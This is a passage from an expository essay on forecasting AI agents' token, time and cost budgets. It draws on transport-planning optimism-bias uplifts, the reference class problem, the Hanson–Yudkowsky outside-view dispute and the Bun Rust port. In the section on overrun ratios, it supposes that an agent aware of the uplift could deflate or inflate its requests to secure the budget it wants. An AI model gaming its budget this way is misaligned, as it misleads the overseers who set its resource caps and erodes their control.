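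Re-reading can be only part of the explanation, though. Bai and colleagues found that forecasts were also too low for output tokens, which the model writes only once. Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens at each turn, not the re-read history, and the forecasts were still low. They were also low in the warehouse, where the budgets were not in tokens. Nobody has tested the idea directly, for instance by telling an agent how often it will re-read its context and checking whether its forecasts improve.

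Garikaparthi favours a third explanation, that models have no internal clock. A model receives no signal of elapsed time while it generates text and cannot observe how fast its hardware runs. This would make time forecasts inaccurate, but it does not explain why they are too high, since an agent without a clock could just as easily guess too low.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested part of this explanation by asking agents how long a finished run had taken. With timestamps and tool timings still in view, Sol's estimates typically missed by a factor of only 1.07. Without those cues, Sol missed by a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra by about 2.6. The agents had evidently been working out the time from what they could read. But before a run there are no timestamps to read, and a clock would show only how much time had passed, not how many steps remained. Similarly, the models that Lin and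 colleagues tested underestimated how many more tokens they would use, even though they could see how many they had used so far.

### Whether this is the planning fallacy

In the token forecasts, agents underestimate their own tasks, as people do, but that meets only half of the definition of the planning fallacy. The forecaster must also know that similar tasks took longer, and an agent that starts a fresh session has no record of its earlier runs unless someone supplies one. Buehler's students could remember running late, but the agents that Bai and colleagues tested had only one invented example, so their error is closer to an uninformed guess. The replayed runs come nearer to the planning fallacy because the model had a record and still guessed low, but that record covered only the earlier part of the same task, not how similar tasks had turned out.

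Most of the agents' time forecasts are too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that their agents err in the opposite direction from people, who tend to underestimate how long a task will take.

If agents underestimate because they lack a record, giving them one should help more than reminding the students of their past did. Slight evidence suggests that a record helps. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, then asked it to forecast five new ones. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. However, the new tasks may have been easier to forecast than the earlier ones, and individual forecasts were still off by factors of two to four.

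GPT-5 forecast too few tokens in Bai and colleagues' experiments and too many seconds in Garikaparthi's, so differences between models don't fully explain the opposite errors for tokens and time. The tasks were different, though, and none of the four papers reports one agent forecasting both tokens and time for the same run. The two token papers don't cover Fable 5.1, Sol or Astra, so newer agents may forecast tokens better, or err in the other direction.

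An agent's token and time forecasts therefore need separate corrections. Suppose the payments agent, which requested 4.0 million tokens, also forecasts that the task will take 60 minutes. Multiplying both figures by 1.36, the factor from its past token use, gives about 5.5 million tokens and 82 minutes. But if its time forecasts are three times too high, as Sol's were on average, the task will take about 20 minutes, and a cap of 82 minutes would let a stuck run continue for about an hour after it should have finished.

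Forecasts of monetary cost also need their own correction, because an agent may misjudge input, output and cached tokens by different amounts. None of the four papers measures how well agents predict what their own tasks will cost in money.

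## Flyvbjerg's uplift: correcting an estimate with past overruns

Multiplying the payments agent's request by 1.36 corrects it for the average gap between past estimates and past costs. But whoever sets the cap still doesn't know how likely the run is to need more than the corrected figure. Funders of roads and railways face the same problem, which Flyvbjerg addressed in 2004 for the British Department for Transport. His *uplift* is a percentage, based on the overruns of past projects, that the funder adds to an estimate to keep the risk of exceeding the new total at a chosen level.

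### From past overruns to an uplift

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) begins with a class of finished projects, such as roads. For each project, the forecaster needs the final cost and the estimate the funder relied on when deciding to build, both in constant prices so that general inflation doesn't count as an overrun. Dividing the final cost by the estimate gives the overrun ratio. A road that was estimated at £100 million and cost £120 million has a ratio of 1.2, or an overrun of 20%.

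The forecaster then sorts the ratios from smallest to largest and plots, for each one, the share of projects with that ratio or a lower one. This curve is the *cumulative distribution*. In Flyvbjerg's class of 172 roads, 40% of projects overran by 10% or less, and 80% overran by 32% or less.

Next the funder chooses an acceptable risk of overrun. If it is 20%, the forecaster uses the curve to find the overrun that 80% of projects stayed within. For roads this is 32%, and adding it to a new estimate of £100 million gives a budget of £132 million. A funder who accepts a 50% risk adds only 15%.

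In symbols, let *E* be the new project's estimate, *F* the cumulative distribution of past overrun ratios and *r* the acceptable risk. The uplift *u* satisfies

1 + *u* = *F*⁻¹(1 − *r*),

and the budget is *E*(1 + *u*). The new project exceeds this budget only if its own ratio is above 1 + *u*, and a share *r* of past projects had ratios that high. The risk is therefore *r* if the new project's ratio behaves like a random draw from the class.

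| 2004 uplifts | Projects in the class | 50% certainty | 80% certainty | 90% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

(The guidance contains a slip that a later paper repeats. It turns a £300 million metro estimate into £504 million at 80% certainty, but adding 57% gives £471 million. The larger figure is what the 90% uplift would give.)

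Some of these percentages are based on very few projects. Only three or four of the 34 bridges and tunnels overran by more than 83%. Three of the 46 railways were British. Flyvbjerg pooled them with the foreign ones after finding no significant difference in overruns, but with only three British cases he could hardly have detected one. He also thought the uplifts were probably too low, because he could include only projects with available data, and managers with large overruns have a reason to withhold theirs.

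Once a project is under way, the guidance reduces the uplift in proportion to the money spent. When 40% of the budget has been spent, 60% of the original uplift remains. Flyvbjerg chose this rule for its simplicity, as he lacked data on how the risk falls. The rule would work poorly for an agent's run, because late setbacks cost the most and by then most of the uplift would be gone.

### The Edinburgh tram

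The first recorded use of the uplifts came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2 on behalf of a committee of the Scottish Parliament. Flyvbjerg reports that the tram's promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million. It had then added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million.

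Arup thought the promoter had prepared this estimate rigorously, using a database of costs and comparisons with other British light railways. Arup then applied the rail uplifts to the base cost of £255 million. The project needed a budget of £357 million (the base cost × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million (the base cost × 1.57) for an 80% chance.

The promoter had allowed for an overrun of 25%, but only 40% of the railways in the class had kept theirs to 33% or less. On that record, Line 2 had at best a 40% chance of costing no more than £320 million. Arup warned that even £400 million was probably low, because the uplifts apply to the estimate on which a funder decides to build, and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

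Edinburgh never built Line 2 as a separate line. The tram that opened in 2014 runs over parts of the planned Lines 1 and 2 and cost about £776 million, almost twice the reference-class forecast. The two figures cover different routes and use different years' prices, so comparing them doesn't show how wrong Arup's forecast was. One project in five should exceed an 80% forecast anyway, so a single overrun couldn't refute it. But the change of route does support Arup's warning that overruns measured from the decision to build leave out whatever happens to a plan before that decision.

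### What the later figures changed

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) recalculated the uplifts for the department. The consultancy's database included Flyvbjerg's, and the rail class grew from 46 projects to 355. The consultancy also removed contingency allowances from the estimates, whereas Flyvbjerg had not known how much contingency his estimates contained.

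| Overruns from the decision to build | 50% level, 2004 | 50% level, 2020 | 80% level, 2004 | 80% level, 2020 | Mean, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% | 22% |
| Rail | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% | 28% |
| IT systems | – | 0% | – | 50% | 42% |

The median overrun for rail halved. Removing contingency from an estimate makes the overrun larger, so it can't explain the fall. The most likely reason is that the 46 railways used in 2004 were a poor sample. For roads, the median barely changed but the 80% level rose by 15 points, perhaps partly because contingency was removed. If the larger class is the better guide, a funder who added 32% to road estimates had more than the intended 20% risk of going over budget.

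The update also gave uplifts for estimates made at two earlier stages, the strategic outline case and the outline case. The medians are the same at all three stages, but the upper levels are much higher early on. For rail, the 80% level is 121% at the strategic outline case, 77% at the outline case and 60% at the decision to build. If Arup had used the 121% uplift, its 80% forecast for Line 2 would have been £564 million.

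These early-stage figures deserve less trust than the rest. For roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and rolling stock, the 80% level is 17 points higher at the outline case than at the decision to build, and another 44 points higher at the strategic outline case. Five classes measured separately would be unlikely to differ by identical amounts, so a common adjustment probably produced the early-stage figures. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), a check of the update for the department, reports a similar pattern in the update's spreadsheet, where several values for different categories matched to 13 decimal places.

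The reviewers' main request was to use means instead of medians. Flyvbjerg had recommended the 50% uplift, which is the median overrun, for funders with many projects, reasoning that savings on some would pay for overruns on others. But the total bill depends on the mean, which is higher than the median in every class in the table. Suppose a department funds 100 railways estimated at £100 million each. Adding the median of 19% gives a budget of £11.9 billion. If the projects overrun by the mean of 30%, they will cost £13 billion.

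The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) uses mean values for its uplifts. For roads, the uplifts are 46%, 23% and 20% at the three stages, based only on British projects. For rail they are 56%, 33% and 30%, and for IT systems 69%, 50% and 42%. The unit's web page lists May 2024 as the date of the previous version, so newer figures may have replaced these.

### Does it forecast better?

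Oxford Global Projects also reviewed studies that compare reference-class forecasting with other methods, and concluded that reference-class forecasting has been more accurate. The consultancy has an interest in that conclusion, and some of the studies support it more strongly than others.

The best-known comparison is by Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016), who used 56 construction projects. They scored each method by its mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the miss as a share of the actual value. The other methods included Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random costs or durations for the parts of a project and adds them up, and earned value management, which updates the forecast from progress so far. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate for cost. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, from projects in the same broad sector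 to projects by the same company, and the narrowest gave the best cost forecasts. The review gives this ranking but not the size of the errors, so we can't tell from it whether the advantage was large enough to matter. Reference-class forecasting was also the most stable method, as expected, because it makes one forecast at the start and never changes it.

Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran a cleaner test on 420 finished buildings in Turkey, calculating uplifts from three quarters of them and applying those uplifts to the rest. The uplifted forecasts were more accurate than the contract sums. In a companion study, reference-class forecasting did best when it started from rough estimates of cost per unit of floor area, which builders make before the design exists. Once a detailed design was available, simple regression and one type of neural network did better.

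Two studies of British offshore wind farms, one of nine projects and one of ten, show only that a project is more likely to finish on time and on budget if its funder first raises the budget and extends the schedule. That would be true of any increase, even an arbitrary one.

Other work in the review suggests combining the two views. For eight car factories, forecasts that merged reference-class data with a statistical model were more accurate than forecasts from either source alone. A study of 65 projects at a chemical company found that the method needs large groups of similar projects, which the company mostly lacked.

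De Reyck and colleagues agree that an outside view is best early on, when nobody has a detailed plan. But they asked Oxford Global Projects to hold back some projects and test the uplifts on them, as Bayram and Al-Jibouri did. They also asked for evidence for its claim that 20 to 30 past projects are enough, such as a comparison of forecasts made since 2004 with the projects' actual costs. The reviewers could not run such tests themselves because the data were confidential.

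### Baselines, causes and spending

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from an estimate made before the design is settled, which makes them look much larger than they do when measured from the signing of the construction contract. They also argued that he infers optimism and deception from the size of overruns without studying what happened on the projects. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied the same year, in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, that overruns should be measured from the estimate at the decision to build, because the funder commits to the project based on that estimate.

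Either starting point works for calculating an uplift, as long as the new estimate is of the same kind as the old ones. The department's figures show how much this matters. Before the 2020 update, its uplift for a road at the decision to build was 3%, while the update found a mean overrun of 22%. De Reyck and colleagues think the two may be compatible, because the department applied its 3% to the average cost from a risk assessment, which already allows for many setbacks, while Oxford Global Projects measured the 22% overrun from the bare estimate. If a risk assessment had raised a £100 million estimate to £118 million, adding 3% would give almost the same result as adding 22% to the original £100 million.

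The disagreement about causes is harder to settle. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui want overruns explained by changes in scope, ground conditions and mistakes that builders have to put right. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues answer that these happen on most projects, so the real cause is that planners keep failing to allow for them. An uplift doesn't need either explanation, but it doesn't help a manager prevent the next overrun. Knowing the causes can also help with forecasting. Oxford Global Projects cites a Saudi study of infrastructure projects in which a model built on the causes of past overruns was more accurate than reference-class forecasting.

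Knowing the cause also matters when practice improves. Flyvbjerg would generally lower an uplift only when audits of finished projects show that overruns have fallen. This stops planners from arguing their way back to an optimistic figure, but it leaves the uplift too high for years after a real improvement. He makes an exception for a project with unusually strong evidence of better risk management, since the uplift should not count a risk that the estimate already includes.

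Flyvbjerg raises the objection that projects will spend an uplift once it is in the budget. He quotes a saying from the construction business, "Reserves will be spent simply because they are there". To discourage this, he recommends tight contracts and making local authorities pay part of any overrun. If projects spend their reserves, their higher final costs enter the data on past projects and raise the next uplift.

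The department's guidance now separates the two purposes. The uplift belongs to the economic case, where the department asks whether a project would still be worth its cost if it overran as past projects have. Contingency in the spending budget comes from the project's own risk assessment. Someone funding an agent could similarly use the uplifted figure to decide whether a task is worth starting, without telling the agent that it may spend that much.

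### IT projects and heavy tails

Half of the 5,303 IT projects in the 2020 update finished at or below their estimates, but the mean overrun was 42%, even after Oxford Global Projects excluded the lowest and highest 5%.

We can use these figures to estimate how far the worst projects overran. Trimming leaves 90 of every 100 projects. About 45 of those did not overrun, and the next 30 overran by at most 50%. For all 90 to average 42%, their overruns must add up to 3,780 percentage points. The group of 30 can account for at most 1,500, so the last 15 must account for at least 2,280, an average of at least 152% each. The five highest, which the mean excludes, overran by at least as much as the worst of those 15.

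A distribution like this has a *heavy tail*: extreme cases are rare but make up a large part of the total. An average uplift therefore suits hardly any project. Adding 42% would give half of IT projects money they don't need, and at least a fifth would still run over, many by a wide margin. An uplift chosen to keep 80% of projects within budget limits how often projects run over, but not by how much. Two classes can both need a 50% uplift to meet that target even if the worst projects overrun by 60% in one and 600% in the other.

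A department that funds many projects and can move money between them might still hope to budget for the average. With a heavy tail it would need a great many projects. In a power law, a common model of such tails, the chance that a ratio exceeds *x* is

P(*R* > *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)^α

for every *x* above some starting value *x*₀. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of a growing sample never settles. If α is between 1 and 2, a mean exists, but one enormous project can still shift the average of a large sample. Three summary figures can't reveal whether IT overruns follow such a law. They do show why the choice of what to trim matters so much. De Reyck and colleagues objected to cutting a fixed 5% from each end, because extreme overruns are a real part of the risk, and suggested removing only values so extreme that they may be errors.

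The tail of agent costs includes stuck runs, which no sensible uplift would cover. This is a reason to combine the forecast with a point at which someone checks the run. Stopping an agent usually loses little, whereas a funder can hardly abandon a half-built tunnel.

### Overrun ratios and actual costs

An uplift is calculated from the overrun ratios of a class of past projects. Seymour Fox's answer to Kahneman, that other curriculum teams took seven to ten years, used only the actual outcomes, regardless of what those teams had estimated. Both procedures are reference-class forecasting, but they can give very different answers for the same task.

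Suppose the 80th-percentile overrun ratio in the payments logs is 1.9 (another invented figure). The uplift is then 90%, which raises the agent's request from 4.0 million tokens to 7.6 million. The 80th percentile of actual token use in the same logs is 2.2 million. Budgeting 1.9 times each run's estimate would have covered 80% of the 200 logged runs, and so would budgeting 2.2 million tokens for every run.

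For an ordinary request, the uplift and the class of actual costs would give nearly the same budget. The agent's past estimates averaged 1.1 million tokens, and adding 90% to that gives 2.1 million. The two budgets differ here because the agent has requested 3.6 times its usual amount. The uplifted budget grows in proportion to the request, while the budget based on actual costs does not depend on it.

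Which figure is nearer the truth depends on what a high estimate has meant in the past. Both are roughly special cases of one formula,

cap = 2.2 million × (estimate ÷ 1.1 million)^*b*.

With *b* = 0 the estimate has no effect, and the cap is 2.2 million. With *b* = 1 the cap rises in step with the estimate and comes to 8.0 million, close to the uplifted figure. With *b* = 0.5 it is 4.2 million, slightly more than the agent requested. The logs can supply *b*. Plotting the logarithm of each run's cost against the logarithm of its estimate and fitting a straight line gives *b* as the slope, which equals

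*b* = ρ · *s*(cost) ÷ *s*(estimate),

where ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms and each *s* is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. A weak correlation lowers *b*, and estimates that all lie close together raise it. If ρ were 0.4 and costs were twice as spread out as estimates, *b* would be 0.8. The scatter around the line would also be wide, so the cap would need a large margin.

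Ratios suit transport because its projects vary widely in size. The 80th percentile of past railway costs would be useless for budgeting a short tram line, whereas even a poor estimate reflects whether a line is short or long. Oxford Global Projects also found no relation between a project's budget and its percentage overrun, which supports using one uplift for large and small projects within a class. De Reyck and colleagues doubted that this extends to projects much smaller than those in the data. The payments logs have a similar gap for large requests. Their estimates average 1.1 million tokens, so probably few are near 4.0 million, and the ratio of 1.9 comes mostly from much smaller requests.

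Actual costs are the better starting point when tasks are of similar size, or when the estimates carry little information. They also have an advantage once the requesting agent knows how the budget is set. The overrun ratios in the logs come from estimates the agent made without expecting an uplift. If it learns that the estimator will add 90%, it can ask for 2.1 million tokens and receive the 4.0 million it wanted. If it does this for every task and its runs use as many tokens as before, all its overrun ratios become 1.9 times as large, and the 80th percentile rises from 1.9 to 1.9², or about 3.6. An estimator who updates the uplift from the new logs will then add 260%, and the agent can divide the budget it wants by 3.6 when it makes its next request.

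The agent can also ask for 8.0 million tokens, which the uplift raises to 15.2 million. Even if the agent is honest, the past ratios stop applying once it learns from its record. When it raises its typical estimate from 1.1 to 1.5 million tokens, its estimates are right on average, but the old uplift still adds 90% and produces a cap of 2.85 million, where about 2.1 million used to be enough.

British road planners changed how they made estimates without any such motive. According to Flyvbjerg, they replaced a standard 10% for contingency with a risk assessment for each project. Adding 32% to an estimate that already contains 10% for contingency is the same as adding 45% to one that contains none (1.10 × 1.32 = 1.45). A table of uplifts therefore goes out of date when estimating practice changes, even if the roads cost the same as before.

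The payments agent's estimates don't affect the 2.2 million token figure. The agent could raise the figure only by using more tokens, which is possible if it knows its caps and uses tokens up to those limits. But the figure is the 80th percentile for code changes of all kinds, and the twelve runs that altered stored data used 2.8 million tokens on average.

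## Why one task belongs to many reference classes

The payments task is a code change, and 20% of the 200 code changes in the logs used more than 2.2 million tokens. It also changes stored data. If eight of the twelve runs that altered stored data used more than 2.2 million tokens, the estimated risk that the new run will exceed a cap of 2.2 million is 20% based on code changes and 67% based on changes to stored data. Both figures are correct and come from the same logs.

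Choosing between such figures is the *reference class problem*. Let *B* be an outcome, such as using more than 2.2 million tokens, and let the new case belong to the classes *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and so on. The recorded frequency of *B* in each class, P(*B* | *A*ᵢ), usually differs between classes. A forecaster needs one probability for the new case, and cannot tell from the frequencies alone which to use. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because it makes each frequency more precise without bringing them closer together.

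### The search for the right class

The logician John Venn observed in the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance* that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. An insurer could estimate this from Englishmen, fifty-year-old men or people with tuberculosis, and would get a different answer each time.

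Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who gave the problem its name, proposed using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. By this rule, John Smith's insurer should use consumptive Englishmen of fifty if there are enough records of them, and drop one of the conditions if there are not. For the payments task, the rule favours the twelve data-altering runs over the full 200 if twelve runs count as reliable statistics, but it doesn't set a minimum number.

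The rule also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the logs include fifteen runs on the payments program, averaging 0.9 million tokens, and none of them altered stored data. The new task belongs with those fifteen runs and with the twelve, but no past run belongs to both groups, so there is no narrower class to use. Taken literally, the rule also favors irrelevant detail. Tasks requested on a Tuesday form a narrower class than tasks in general, but keeping only the Tuesday runs would discard most of the record without improving the estimate.

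Wesley Salmon's answer deals with the Tuesdays. In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* (1977), Salmon calls a class *A* homogeneous with respect to an outcome *B* if no property *C* divides it into parts where *B* has a different frequency. A property is relevant, and the class needs dividing, if

P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*).

Whether a task alters stored data is relevant by this test, since it moves the frequency from 20% to 67%. The day of the week presumably is not. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a book review that the same idea also lets us merge classes, because any two combinations of features that give the same distribution of outcomes belong in one class. If date changes and currency changes turned out to have the same distribution of costs, an estimator could merge them and have more cases to use.

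The difficulty is that Salmon's requirement rules out every such property, including any that nobody has found. Lehman (1972), in *Statistical Explanation*, argued that scientific explanations cannot in general meet it. Alberto Coffa objected more broadly that the only homogeneous classes are trivial ones, in which every member has the same outcome. Salmon (1974) discusses this objection in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity'*. If earlier causes determine how every run turns out, for example, some property separates the runs that will exceed 2.2 million tokens from those that won't, and the class can be divided until every frequency is 0 or 1.

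Even if homogeneous classes exist, nobody could recognise one from a log. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that homogeneity must hold for every possible way of dividing the data, so no finite amount of data can confirm it. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, but the payments logs contain only 200 runs.

An estimator can use a weaker standard, which requires that no feature both recorded in the logs and known before the run divides the class into groups with different costs. Repeated runs of one model on one problem nearly meet this standard, because nothing known at the start distinguishes the cheap runs from the expensive ones.

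Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that defining probability as something other than a frequency does not remove the problem. On the classical theory, which counts equally possible outcomes, a probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical theory, it depends on which evidence one takes as given. On the propensity theory, where a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, it depends on which features define the set-up.

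The subjective theory, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, seems to face the reference class problem once its probabilities are used to set budgets. A person can believe to degree 0.4 that the payments run will exceed its cap without consulting any class, but it is hard to see why anyone should set a budget by that 0.4 if nothing connects it with how often runs exceed their caps. Requiring beliefs to match frequencies makes the connection, but someone must then choose which class of runs to take the frequency from. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) endorses Hájek's argument and adds that the important work is finding out which objective facts should constrain a person's beliefs.

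Hájek himself proposes treating every probability as conditional. The payments run then has a 20% chance of exceeding 2.2 million tokens given that it is a code change, and a 67% chance given that it alters stored data. These figures do not conflict, because the run has no single, unconditional chance of exceeding that threshold. He concedes that this leaves the practical question open, so whoever sets the cap still has to choose which figure to act on.

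### Why a narrower class is not always better

A forecast from a reference class can be wrong because the past tasks in the class differ from the new one, or because the few on record happened to be unusual. Narrowing the class makes its tasks more like the new one but leaves fewer of them, so one or two unusual cases affect the forecast more.

Suppose the data-altering runs in the payments logs have a standard deviation of 1.0 million tokens. The average of twelve such runs will typically differ from the true average for data-altering runs by 1.0/√12, or about 0.29 million. The average of all 200 runs has much less sampling error, but it is 1.3 million below the average of the twelve. That gap is far more than chance would explain in a sample of twelve, so the narrower class is clearly better here.

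Now suppose two of the twelve runs changed how a program stores dates, as the new task does. An average of two runs typically misses by 0.71 million tokens. Using just those two would pay off only if date changes really cost about 0.65 million more or less than other changes to stored data, and two runs are too few to find out whether they do. (An estimator with good logs has other options, such as pooling, which blends the narrow average with the broad one, and testing candidate classes on runs held back for the purpose.)

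### The quarrel over the outside view

The same problem, with much larger classes, was central to a 2008 dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. They were arguing about how the world would change if machines became able to improve themselves. Hanson wrote that growth had mostly been steady through history, but had jumped to a much faster rate a few times with little warning. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles in about 15 years. Hanson extended the series and estimated a doubling time of one to two weeks for the next period of growth.

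Hanson also warned that even people who know the outside view works better keep reasoning from the details, because the details let them show off what they know. They justify this by explaining why the present case is exceptional, as people did when they thought the old rules no longer applied to dot-com companies. He therefore expected to hear similar excuses about the next jump, and recommended listening to them warily.

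Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), which starts with a case on which the two men agree. A student says she planned to finish each of her last three assignments nine or ten days early, but finished them one, one and two days early. She plans to finish the next one eight days early. It is sensible to forecast that she will finish one day early, and to stop there without hearing why this time will be different.

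Yudkowsky argues that the forecaster is entitled to stop because there are many past cases, they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces were at work in all of them. He compares it to drawing another ball from a barrel after already drawing many similar ones. The student's past plans have also been worthless as forecasts, which is a separate reason to ignore her current plan.

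Yudkowsky argues that none of this carries over to Hanson's forecast. Brains, hunting, farming and industry are only four cases, and they differ greatly from each other and from self-improving machines. Experiments showing that details mislead people about homework are no evidence that details mislead people about a kind of event that has never happened, so they cannot justify discounting arguments about how such an event would work.

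Yudkowsky's best-known complaint is about what he calls *reference class tennis*. One commenter had put the prediction of an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which by the commenter's count had never come true. Hanson classed it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky says that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the appearance of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. Each of them chose a class that yields the conclusion he already held. Whatever happens, people will say afterwards that the class that matched the outcome was the right one. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept that the predictions will be weak and vague.

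Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He wrote that the inside and outside views are ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views rely on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He argued for examining how well grounded the concepts are, and suggested asking how others had fared when they reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

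Yudkowsky is right that evidence about homework doesn't show that a forecast from four episodes in the history of growth is reliable. But his condition, that the new case must come from the same class as the past ones, is easy to abuse. Buehler's students explained each late project by circumstances peculiar to it, which amounts to saying that it belonged to a different class. Hanson's demand for a track record is a useful check on that claim, and it applies equally to whoever proposes the class.

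Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer on the future of AI, came to think that the term "outside view" was doing harm. His *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists eight things he had heard people call the outside view. Besides reference classes, they include extending a trend, deferring to expert surveys, averaging several methods, adjusting intuitively for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known forecasting model appears both on this list and on his list of inside views.

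He argues that the evidence behind the outside view is evidence for reference-class forecasting. His impression is that only about a fifth of uses of the phrase involve a reference class, and he argues that the rest gain credibility from evidence that doesn't support them. He wants people to drop the phrase and name the method. He calls a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an *analogy*, which is like a reference class held to lower standards. One reviewer of the essay replied that people misuse plenty of good words, and that asking someone what they mean by "outside view" would be enough. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

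For budgets, Kokotajlo's advice is sound whatever one thinks of the phrase "outside view". Someone who says "Tasks like this usually take twice as long" is correcting by feel, while an estimator using a reference class can name the runs in it, count them and give their distribution.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, recommends starting with the outside view and then adjusting for the details of the case. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe how good forecasters start from the frequency of the outcome in some broad class (the base rate) and only then adjust it, as Kahneman does with his baseline prediction. Starting with the details risks anchoring the forecast to a figure that has no basis. Kokotajlo warns that people often follow a looser rule instead, averaging some outside-view and some inside-view forecasts with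 weights chosen by intuition. He says that neither Tetlock nor the tournament results support that.

With Tetlock's order, the choice of first class matters less, as long as past runs include the features being adjusted for. An estimator who starts from the average of 1.5 million tokens for all 200 payments runs, then adjusts because the task alters stored data, reaches 2.8 million, the same figure as one who started with the twelve. But adjusting for a feature that no past run had requires an inside-view judgment, and if the adjustment is large, the base rate contributes little to the estimate.

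All of them would forecast the student's homework the same way. They disagree about whether a new case comes from the same causal process as the old ones. Hanson thinks the past jumps in growth are similar enough that the next one will resemble them, while Yudkowsky thinks that whatever produced farming has no bearing on self-improving machines. Surface similarity isn't enough to settle the question. The two game-making runs described earlier used the same model and the same request, but their different harnesses made their costs very different. Judging whether two cases share a process requires knowing something about what drives the cost, so even a forecaster who ignores the plan for the new task needs a little of the inside view to choose a reference class.

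### Bun, from Zig to Rust

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Bun had suffered from crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. The figures that follow are from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model worked at once, and the finished code was merged after 11 days. The copies read 5.9 billion tokens at full price and 72 billion from the cache, and wrote 690 million. At list prices this would have cost about $165,000.

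Imagine an estimator in April who has to forecast this task. Three classes suggest themselves.

*Past rewrites by people* would have led to a forecast of about a year, which is how long Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed. He also considers rewrites historically "a terrible idea". The port took 11 days, so this forecast was more than 30 times too long. The gap in money was smaller, since three engineers at an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost $750,000, between four and five times the price of the tokens.

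The comparison depends on which date counts as the end of the work, as it did with Flyvbjerg's roads. The 11 days ended when the code had passed all of Bun's tests and Sumner merged it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began shipping with the Rust version on 17 June, about six weeks after the work started, and in early July the version for general users was still in preview. By then the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. The one-year figure is also Sumner's own guess about something nobody tried.

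*Ordinary code fixes by agents* would instead have led to a forecast that was far too low. A typical fix uses a few million tokens at most, and the Bun port used 78.6 billion. Multiplying the invented median of 1.2 million tokens from the payments logs by the port's 1,448 files gives only 1.7 billion, about 45 times too low. A fix changes a few places in a program that already works. In the port, nearly all of the code had to be working before any of it would run, and agents had to return to the same files repeatedly.

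An estimator who treated the task as *mechanical translation* would have expected the work to grow with the number of lines and go very fast. That was right for writing the code. The record of changes shows about 757,000 lines added between seven in the morning and four in the afternoon of 4 May. But, as Sumner puts it, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." Untangling circular dependencies between parts of the program exposed some 16,000 compiler errors. After those came crashes at start-up, and then 972 failing test files in the first run on the project's test servers. The estimate would have been about right for the first day but would have left out the next nine or ten days of work.

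The three forecasts were not equally well founded. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. There were no statistics on agent-made ports of programs this size, so the estimator would have had to widen the class to include rewrites by people, and would have forecast a year. Yudkowsky's condition rules that class out, since the work was being done in a completely different way. Someone as wary as Hanson could reply that "the new model changes everything" is the sort of excuse that usually turns out wrong. An estimator who started from a year and adjusted, as Tetlock advises, would have needed to make an extraordinary adjustment. Even cutting the forecast to a fifth, which would have seemed bold in April, would have left it at ten weeks.

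Several facts known beforehand did favour translation over rewriting. The agents had a complete program to copy, and Sumner told them to keep its design. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version and check it with more than a million assertions. The compiler gave the agents a list of errors, and they could divide the files and errors among themselves. So the agents could find out what was still wrong without asking a person.

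But these facts describe the task, and most of them would also have held for a team of people. Sumner's estimate of a year was for people with the same code and tests. The difference between a year and 11 days came from who did the work, and the estimator had no past cases to show how much that would matter. Sumner did not expect the attempt to succeed. He planned to spend a week finding out whether it would, and changed his mind after a few days, when a large share of the tests began to pass.

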